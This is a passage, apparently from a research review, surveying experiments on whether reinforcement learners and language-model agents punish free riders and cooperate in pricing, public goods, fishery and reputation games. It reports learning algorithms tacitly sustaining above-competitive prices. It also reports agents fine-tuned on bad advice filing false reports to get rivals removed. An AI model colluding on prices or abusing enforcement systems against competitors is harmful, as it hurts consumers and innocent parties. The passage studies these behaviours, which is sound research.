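The learners settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. High profits alone do not show that the learners would punish a price cut, so Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had stopped changing and then forced one learner to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to roughly their earlier prices over the next several periods. The price war was milder than a full return to competitive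 pricing, but it usually left the learner that had cut its price first worse off.

An experimenter has to check that punishment makes defection unprofitable, because a response can look like punishment and still be too weak. Suppose two players are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2. Both follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which means they cooperate if both made the same move in the last round and defect otherwise. If one of them defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. This is retaliation followed by forgiveness, but the defector earns 2 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of 1 in each. At a delta of 0.8, the defector gains 0.2 points overall.

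Other studies challenge the idea that learners reach high prices because they have learned to punish. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners could keep profits above the competitive level even without memory of earlier rounds, which they would have needed to punish. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such outcomes may result from too little exploration, with learners settling on high prices before properly trying the alternatives. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depended heavily on the learning rule. Algorithms that also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged came much closer to competitive pricing.

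These studies don't refute the evidence from the forced price cut. A program without memory could not have reacted to the cut, so Calvano and colleagues' programs must have learned different responses to different prices. But this reaction could be a by-product of learning rather than the reason prices rose. Once two programs settle on a pair of prices, they rarely encounter others, so their responses to other prices may date from early in training, when both were still choosing almost at random.

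A test can force one program to raise its price instead of cutting it. This doesn't hurt the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. If a price war follows anyway, the programs may be reacting to any disturbance rather than to undercutting in particular.

### What each test can miss

A forced deviation tests agents against partners they already know, so it can't show how they would treat a newcomer who cooperates differently. In the two-pot game, suppose three players give all their tokens to the left pot and a newcomer gives all of its to the right. Each player then earns 29 tokens, compared with 32 if the newcomer had joined the others. A free rider in the newcomer's place would have earned 44. The newcomer gains nothing from its mistake, but a group that fines every departure from its custom would fine both. A test should therefore include harmless deviations as well as defections,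 and count how often the agents punish each.

Melting Pot includes newcomers with other customs, but its designers decide which strangers the agents meet. An agent that punishes too little can still do well if the strangers are harmless. Effective punishment can also look wasteful if the strangers never respond to it. The beam partly avoids this second problem because it removes intruders whether or not they learn. For the same reason, success with the beam does not show that the agents can deter anyone.

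Both kinds of test can also miss a slow exploiter. Suppose a player in the public goods game gives 18 tokens each round instead of 20. It gains only 1.2 tokens a round, and each of the others loses 0.8, so they may assume the difference is accidental. After 100 rounds the exploiter has gained 120 tokens, ten times the gain from one round of complete defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate tit-for-tat agents could eventually respond, because they keep a running total of their partner's gains. An agent that judges each round separately could pass a test with one large defection and still be exploited by this player.

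An experimenter can search for unforeseen weaknesses by training a new selfish agent against the group while the group's own learning is off, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with pairs in Coins. Melting Pot's exploiters don't serve this purpose because they train against the background population, not the agents under test. Training a new agent this way can reveal a slow exploiter or a loophole, but a failed search may only mean that the agent didn't train for long enough.

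Even this leaves out what happens if the group keeps learning. Punishers who learn from their current reward may stop fining before the defector has learned to give, as in the earlier calculation with four learners. An experimenter who lets only the defector learn would not see this.

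## Do language-model agents pay to punish free riders?

A language model can read in its prompt what a fine does, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover this by trial and error. The model's training text probably also included similar games and people's reasons for punishing free riders. In most tests, its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can't gradually unlearn punishment as independent learners do. It adapts only by reading a record of earlier rounds, which the experimenter adds to the prompt. Whether it pays for a fine therefore depends on its training, the wording of the prompt, and the earlier rounds.

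### A choice between fines and rewards

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people, in which players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

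Members of the group with sanctions then had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent could either take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1. If all seven agents were in this group, one of them would gain about 15.4 tokens by keeping its first 20 instead of contributing them. The other members could more than cancel that gain by spending 6 tokens in total on fines, which would take 18 from the free rider. To cancel it with rewards, they would have to give every contributor at least 16 tokens more than the free rider in every round, whereas the threat of a fine costs nothing while everyone contributes. But each token spent on a fine lowers the group's total by 4, while rewards only move tokens between members.

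The agents could see recent contributions and payoffs but could not talk to one another. The experimenters relabelled the agents every round, so no agent could track a particular free rider or take revenge on a particular punisher. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
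| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People punished more than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite.

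Agents with a low ratio can still have paid for fines. Since rewards leave the group's total unchanged, any shortfall in the average payoff must come from fines. Llama agents contributed enough to earn about 51 tokens a round but earned only 47, so each spent roughly 1 token a round on fines. They seem to have used most of their other sanctioning tokens to reward one another. GPT-4o agents lost almost nothing to fines. The o3-mini agents at high effort lost about 11 tokens a round and earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

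Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. Agents running the four models without reasoning training settled into high contributions. The o1-mini agents left the group that allowed sanctions and gradually cut their contributions to nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents kept giving a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. The o1-preview agents and the high-effort o3-mini agents alternated between cooperation and defection, though the researchers could afford only one run of each, compared with five for the other models.

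Fear of fines probably did not keep the Llama agents contributing. In single runs with different rules, they gave 18.8 tokens when a fine took only 1 token from its target and 18.5 when it cost the punisher 3. The o1-mini agents gave less when the return on contributions was higher, at 1.4 tokens with a multiplier of 2.5 compared with 5.4 with a multiplier of 1.6.

The cooperative agents also had few free riders to punish. The researchers defined free-riding as giving 5 tokens or less, and none of the four models without reasoning training ever did so. These models could therefore have fined rarely because they lacked targets as well as because they were reluctant to punish. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by placing a programmed free rider in each group.

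The comparison between reasoning models and the others is also weaker than the title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the other models in more than reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the tests in early 2025, and later results are mixed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) cites several reports, including the CoopEval benchmark, that stronger models cooperate less. But when Rehm turned on extended reasoning in newer models that shared a failing fishery, the proportion of groups that lasted without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%.

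### Fines that did not raise contributions

The effect of fines is easier to see in a test without rewards. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeats the four-player game with fines that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. The agents ran Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. After ten rounds, people contributed far more when they could punish than when they could not, but agents contributed slightly less when they could punish.

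| Players | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Without fines, the agents gave more than people did, so they had less room to improve. They also often fined the wrong players. In groups running the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter models, agents that gave more received more punishment. Revenge does not explain this, since being fined in one round had almost no connection with fining others in the next. Agents running the largest model fined low contributors more, but this did not raise contributions either.

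One reason may be that the agents hardly reacted to what happened in the game. Without fines, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. An agent that keeps giving about the same amount won't learn much from a fine. Yet when Teo asked the largest model what it would give if the others gave a stated amount, its answers rose with that amount about as steeply as people's do. The model could respond to others' contributions when the question stated them, but it did not reproduce the human pattern over ten rounds.

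Teo called the fines "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points", and none of these words consistently raised contributions. In groups running the 14-billion-parameter model, agents gave 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and only 5.9 with the softer "points".

These results need repeating with other models. The paper is a single researcher's working draft and has not been peer reviewed. Teo's program recorded any answer it could not read as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. The agents' choice of targets varied with the wording as well as the model size, and Teo treats that finding as unsettled. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models, so results from one model family are a poor guide to how others behave.

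### When agents write the rules

Agents can also agree on a rule for punishing free riders instead of deciding each case separately. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules from an outside optimiser. Six GPT-OSS-120B agents played a public goods game for 40 rounds, with 10 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.5. They could spend up to 3 tokens at a time on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, the simulation removed the poorest agent.

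In the deliberating groups, each agent could propose two changes to the rules every ten rounds, and the group decided on them by majority vote. The optimiser instead used the same language model to write and revise rules before the game, keeping those that scored well in trial runs. Under its best set of rules, agents were to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would do so, and spend 1 token to fine someone who had given less in the previous round.

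Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 deliberating groups, ten in the public goods game and ten in each of two other environments. No group adopted a rule under which members would pay to punish one another. All but one adopted penalties that an authority would impose, such as automatic deductions from agents that gave too little. The simulation did not carry out these deductions, so the penalties had no effect unless agents chose to comply.

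The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. But their published count includes only adopted rules, so it would leave out any punishment rule that the agents proposed and then voted down. Fines were also available only in the ten public goods groups.

Groups with the optimiser's rules did best in the public goods game. The researchers scored each group by dividing its agents' average wealth by what an agent would earn if it stayed to the end and everyone contributed fully. Because removed agents stop earning, a group that always contributes everything scores 0.75. Groups with the optimiser's rules averaged 0.744, compared with 0.557 for deliberating groups and 0.479 for groups without rules.

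Nearly everyone contributed, so there was hardly anyone to fine. The instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough to produce these contributions, but the researchers did not test the rules without the fine. The agents kept following that instruction when the multiplier fell to 0.75 and contributing made the group poorer, and they then scored worse than the other groups.

Agents without rules may have punished each other too. Niranjani and colleagues report no spending on fines in any public goods run, but their other figures suggest there was some. With a multiplier of 1, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, so any group that imposes no fines should score 0.75. Groups without rules averaged only 0.65, while deliberating groups averaged 0.73 and groups with the optimiser's rules 0.75. The overall scores, which include a deduction for punishment, are also too low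 by a matching amount. If agents without rules had spent about 2.4% of their tokens on fines, that would explain both gaps. They had a selfish reason to do so, because paying 1 token to take 3 from a rival made the rival more likely to be the poorest agent at the next removal.

### Laws that remove a member

In Rehm's fishery, the agents' laws did take effect. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. They hold discussions and write laws as short computer programs. The simulation tests each law and shows the agents its immediate effects before they vote. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch falls to 28 units a round, enough for only four agents. The experiment covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

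Across three levels of scarcity, agents without extended reasoning proposed 2,171 laws.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would not take effect yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents drafted laws to remove members but rarely passed them. These laws were mostly a response to scarcity rather than free-riding, since individual agents hardly ever took more than the whole group's sustainable catch. Agents also gave up nothing by voting, so the results concern whether they would impose a severe sanction, not whether they would give anything up to do so.

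Some of the rejected laws would have removed more members than necessary. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members would have removed at least two at once, although a healthy lake could still feed four agents. Groups could also survive without removing anyone. When Rehm gave groups a starting reserve of 100 units, 11 of 40 lasted without anyone starving, the same number as with extended reasoning. Ten of those 11 kept all five members, whereas every successful group with extended reasoning had removed someone.

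Rehm presented the same law in different ways to find out what changed the votes. When the law would remove an agent immediately, it passed on 8% of ballots that named the agent and 15% of ballots that said one unnamed agent would leave. When the removal would come in a later round, it passed on 33% of ballots that named the agent and 55% of ballots that named nobody. Most agents in this last case had noticed the delayed removal, since two thirds mentioned it when explaining their votes. The agents were therefore more willing to approve a sanction when it was delayed and its target was unnamed.

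### When a sanction removes a rival

Agents punish others more readily when they benefit directly from doing so. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents that competed for attention on social media, chatbots that competed for users, and fishing companies that shared a lake. Agents had to follow rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report permanently removed the reported agent, even if the report was false.

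The researchers fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code, and another on good advice and secure code. Each version ran half the agents in every group. Neither had any training in reporting. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke more rules. In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports were false, and some of them explicitly reasoned that a report would get rid of a competitor. In both settings, agents that had followed the rules disappeared nearly as fast as those that had broken them.

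In the fishery, the same badly trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these reports were also self-interested, because an agent in a fishery gains most by removing those that overfish, whereas an agent competing for customers gains by removing any competitor. But when the researchers instead used prompts to make agents compete aggressively, those agents filed many false reports in the fishery too.

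Some reports that counted as false may have been true, because the language model that judged whether agents had broken the rules missed some violations that a more expensive judge detected. Even so, these agents could readily sanction others when doing so helped them compete. The reports are weak evidence of whether an agent would give up reward to punish, because removing a rival benefits the agent directly, as firing the beam does in the apple-harvesting world.

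Ye and Steinhardt made the system harder to abuse by tracking each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. When their best and simplest versions removed bad agents at the same rate, the best version removed good agents half as often.

### Inability, trained niceness or the prompt?

Inability cannot explain all of the reluctance to punish. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a workable rule for fining free riders when it served as the optimiser, but groups of agents running the same model did not adopt one. Inability better explains the results for the smaller Qwen models, which often fined the agents that gave the most.

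Training may make models too agreeable to punish free riders, but the evidence is indirect. Companies usually train a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions and be helpful. Teo found that Qwen models with this extra training started the public goods game with higher contributions than base models. But Teo reports punishment results only for the models with the extra training, so we can't tell whether that training made them less willing to fine free riders. A direct test would let both versions of a model punish the same free rider. Ye and Steinhardt's experiment shows, however, that training on unrelated material can change how a model uses sanctions.

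Agents' stated ethical concerns don't determine how they vote. Rehm asked agents whether they had ethical concerns about a law that would permanently remove one named member. They reported concerns on over 90% of ballots, whatever their instructions, but their votes varied widely. Under the harshest scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when given a sentence about their duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when told to act in their own interest.

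The prompt had less effect on votes to remove another agent. Across all levels of scarcity, the sentence about duty raised approval by an average of 6 percentage points and the one about self-interest by 13. A note that the removed agent would die lowered approval by only 10 points. Approval fell by 28 points when the prompt required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided.

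The deliberating agents and the optimiser also received different prompts. The optimiser's instructions explained why agents gain by free-riding and listed fines among the available moves. A separate prompt for judging its rules included the question of whether they would help resist free-riding. The deliberating agents' prompt for proposing rules mentioned neither free-riding nor fines, though the agents had read about both in the game's instructions. They might have adopted fines if their prompt had raised free-riding as directly.

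Rehm's ballots also gave agents no evidence that the member had done anything wrong. The 28-point drop suggests that such evidence matters to them, so they might be more willing to remove a member who had a documented record of free-riding and had already been warned.

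## Do language-model groups reach the better outcome when the game repeats?

Players in a repeated game can punish a defector without fines by no longer cooperating with that player. By the folk theorem, this threat can make cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so only experiments can show which one a group of language models will reach.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The models played in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and made over 50,000 decisions.

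The language models faced four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. They earn $5 each if both name $5, but each gains by naming a price just below the other's, and this reasoning leads both to name $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Sharing gives them 10 each, but a player who keeps the returns gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

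The newer models almost always defected when they played each game only once. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it usually defected in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways and scored the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Rules | What they add | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | Nothing | 0.07 |
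| Repetition | The same partners meet again and see the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change every round, and players see a new partner's recent games | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long record | Players also see the recent games of that partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Mediators | Players can let a mediator with a publicly known plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 |

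With repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. That chance was high enough that a selfish player should cooperate if a defection ends cooperation for good. The minimum is 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game.

### What the theorem leaves open

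Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these rules can support cooperation. When a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, mediators and contracts can make the preferred outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. With the short record, however, the proof does not guarantee that players would want to carry out their threats.

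Like the proof of the folk theorem, this proof relies on a threat. In this case, players return to the bad equilibrium after any deviation. A mediator can carry out this threat within a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both let it choose, but defects for a player if only that player lets it choose. A player who rejects the mediator and defects then gets 1 instead of 2.

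A contract can change the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must give 2 points to the other. A lone defector then keeps 1 of its 3 points, and its partner ends up with 2. Each player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all of these rules. If the others always defect, reject every contract and never use a mediator, a player gains nothing by trying to cooperate alone. The theorem therefore cannot explain why contracts scored 0.80 and the long record only 0.23.

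Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that some rules make it easier for a model to see how its incentives have changed. A contract states the new payments, whereas a model that sees a partner's record must interpret it. The models also wrote the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use, so one good proposal could be enough for the whole group. Tewolde warns that other versions might produce a different ranking. For example, the models in the reputation games had no way to agree on how to judge a partner's record.

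### When better-scoring models spread

The averages give every model equal weight, but users may abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues estimated the effect with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which types that earn more than average become more common. In its simplest form,

new share of a type = old share × its average payoff / the population's average payoff

Suppose half of a population plays tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the other half always defects. If games last five rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 10 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player earns 4 and the defector 7. Tit-for-tat therefore averages 7 points and defection 6, so the share of tit-for-tat players rises from 50% to about 54% in one step. As their share rises, tit-for-tat players meet each other more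 often and their advantage grows.

If the game is played only once, defectors always earn more than cooperators and take over. The models followed the same pattern. Over 1,000 steps, the score in single games fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared from the population. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the game was repeated, and it reached about 1 with mediators and contracts.

The models did not learn during these steps; the calculation only changed how often each of them met the others. The 0.99 therefore describes a population that has lost its weaker cooperators, not how well a given model plays with strangers. The starting mixture can also matter. In the example, defection spreads if fewer than a quarter of the players start with tit-for-tat.

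### Where the models failed to cooperate

Repetition helped groups reach the better outcome most in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Early defection can persist, because two players who both start by defecting and then copy each other's moves never cooperate.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also often failed to hunt stag in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues used as a separate check. Hunting hare can be the better choice for a player who doubts its partner, so this was not necessarily a mistake. Every added rule except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Contracts may have been too complicated for these models.

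Changing partners hurt cooperation the most. Under the reputation rules, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. They then defected against 80–100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. That could be reasonable punishment, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a player gained little by building a good reputation.

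The models cooperated slightly less when they had the long record, even though it can show whether a partner defected against a cooperator or was punishing a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated less under the reputation rules when further rounds were more likely, although a good reputation should be more valuable in a longer game.

### Sharing a resource for many rounds

A group that shares a resource has to plan ahead as well as deal with defectors. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could do both. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

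The group can take 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, which the agents finish in the third. A small excess can therefore ruin the lake before its effects seem serious.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three similar settings: the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river.

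| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |

Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. These models are now old, but the experiment introduced two tests that remain useful. In the first, a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they'd had three months to establish a custom. The share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a lot at first but caught less after talking with the others, who could not fine it.

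In the second test, agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and they preserved the resource much better. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also included the largest catch per agent that the stock could sustain. The improvement could have come from the moral reason for restraint or from being given this limit instead of having to calculate it.

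Rehm ran this kind of test on newer models, in a fishery where agents wrote their own penalties. Another successor, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026), removes communication altogether. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent produces some energy by day but needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours more at night, so the group needs 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. The reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty.

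Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prompted each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce future supply for everyone. They varied how quickly the reserve could renew itself. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full on average, from 0 (never below) to 1 (always empty).

| Fastest renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
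|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the agents could have kept the reserve half full at first if each had used about 0.46 kilowatt-hours less per round, under 5% of what they needed at night. Yet the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. Because of their earlier use, the agents had to buy energy from outside, over 90% of it in the second half of the game.

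Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish players would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but would drain it at 0.90, much as the models did. The models behaved like impatient players, though they may have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve renewed. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

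The agents also had little chance to enforce restraint. They could see the level of the reserve but not who had drained it, and unlike the GovSim agents, they could not warn one another. An agent that responded to overuse by drawing more would have hurt everyone.

### Cooperation over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether agents could pass on ways of cooperating. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in changing pairs. One agent in each pair can donate units to the other, who receives twice the amount donated. Partners do not meet again, so a donor benefits only if other agents treat it better because of its record.

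Each agent writes a strategy before the game. After 12 rounds, the richest half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations. Within a generation, an agent that donates less keeps more, so selection favours stingy agents unless enough donors refuse to help them.

Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies added more elaborate ways of withholding donations from free riders, some of which also depended on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups earned still more, while groups running the other two models gained nothing. But results varied even between runs with the same model, depending on which strategies its agents first wrote.

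*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation rose over the generations with Claude and fell with GPT-4o. It also repeats Vallinder and Hughes's own caveat that selection may not have caused these changes. If Claude tends to make any strategy it reads a little more generous, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. A comparison group with random survival would show how much selection adds.

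Selection had worse effects in much larger populations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program that plays the game. The researchers collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half from prompts asking for a strategy that served the group and half from prompts asking for a selfish one.

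Because the programs are fixed, Willis and colleagues could check how each one responds to every possible history of a short four-player game, which provides direct evidence of conditional strategies. In the public goods game, the group-minded programs from Claude and GPT typically cooperated if at least one of the other three players had cooperated in the previous round, while Gemini's typically did so only if all three had.

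The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and prompt type of higher earners. The table shows the group's total welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish prompts took over in the large groups. If half the users choose group-minded prompts, about 6% of four-player groups are entirely group-minded. These groups earn a lot, which encourages others to copy them. With 64 players, such a group almost never forms, so group-minded programs are usually grouped with selfish ones that exploit them. The programs also receive only the number of players who cooperated, which one defector among 64 hardly changes.

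These results apply to anonymous players whose programs can change during a game only in ways already written into them. The outcome also depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, although larger groups remained at greater risk of a bad outcome.

### Strategy, habit or a remembered answer?

A model may cooperate because it expects others to respond to its moves, because it has a habit of doing its share, or because it remembers the recommended answer to a famous game. These reasons can all produce the same score when the other players cooperate, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the game so that they lead to different moves.

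*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests for habit using a game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot ends up below 120, there is a known risk that a disaster destroys everything the players have kept. If each player gives 20 in total, the group meets the target and everyone keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of 36 when the risk is 10% but only 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does better on average by giving nothing when the risk is below 50% and by meeting the target when it is above 50%.

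Most models gave about 20 at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and giving could help nobody. The original prompt had said that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues then replaced it with neutral wording and a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Average given per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
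|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini stopped giving when there was no risk, but they still gave as much at 10% risk as at 90%. A player who badly wanted to avoid losing everything might do this too, so their giving at zero risk without the selfish goal is clearer evidence of a habit. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk, and it did so only with the selfish goal.

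Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT which choice paid more on average. The models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but their answers hardly affected how much they gave. Models' stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why they cooperate. This also applies to CoopEval, where most of the models' written reasoning appealed to their own payoff and to equilibrium play.

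The models reacted to their partners, but usually not in the most profitable way. In 1,000 games with five scripted partners, they played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the best choice was to give exactly 20. When their partners never gave anything, Qwen and Grok each gave over 10 units after the group could no longer reach the target.

A group that relies on a fixed habit can also fail when one member is replaced. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, usually without exceeding it. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Qwen still earned more than its partners, as the player who gives the least in a group always does.

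That advantage matters if people copy the most successful model. In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Willis and colleagues varied group size rather than population size, so these results do not contradict theirs.

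It is harder to show that a model is repeating a textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears often in training text, but they did not test either idea. When the same partners kept meeting, cooperation in that game hardly changed as they varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. A memorised answer could explain this, but so could good reasoning, because cooperation is worthwhile whenever that chance is at least 0.5.

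Older models did react to changes that should not have mattered. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the best strategy the same. They also called the moves "Option A" and "Option B" and ran the game in English and Vietnamese. How often the models cooperated depended on the size of the payoffs, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Models that calculated the best reply or followed a firmly remembered strategy would not have varied in this way.

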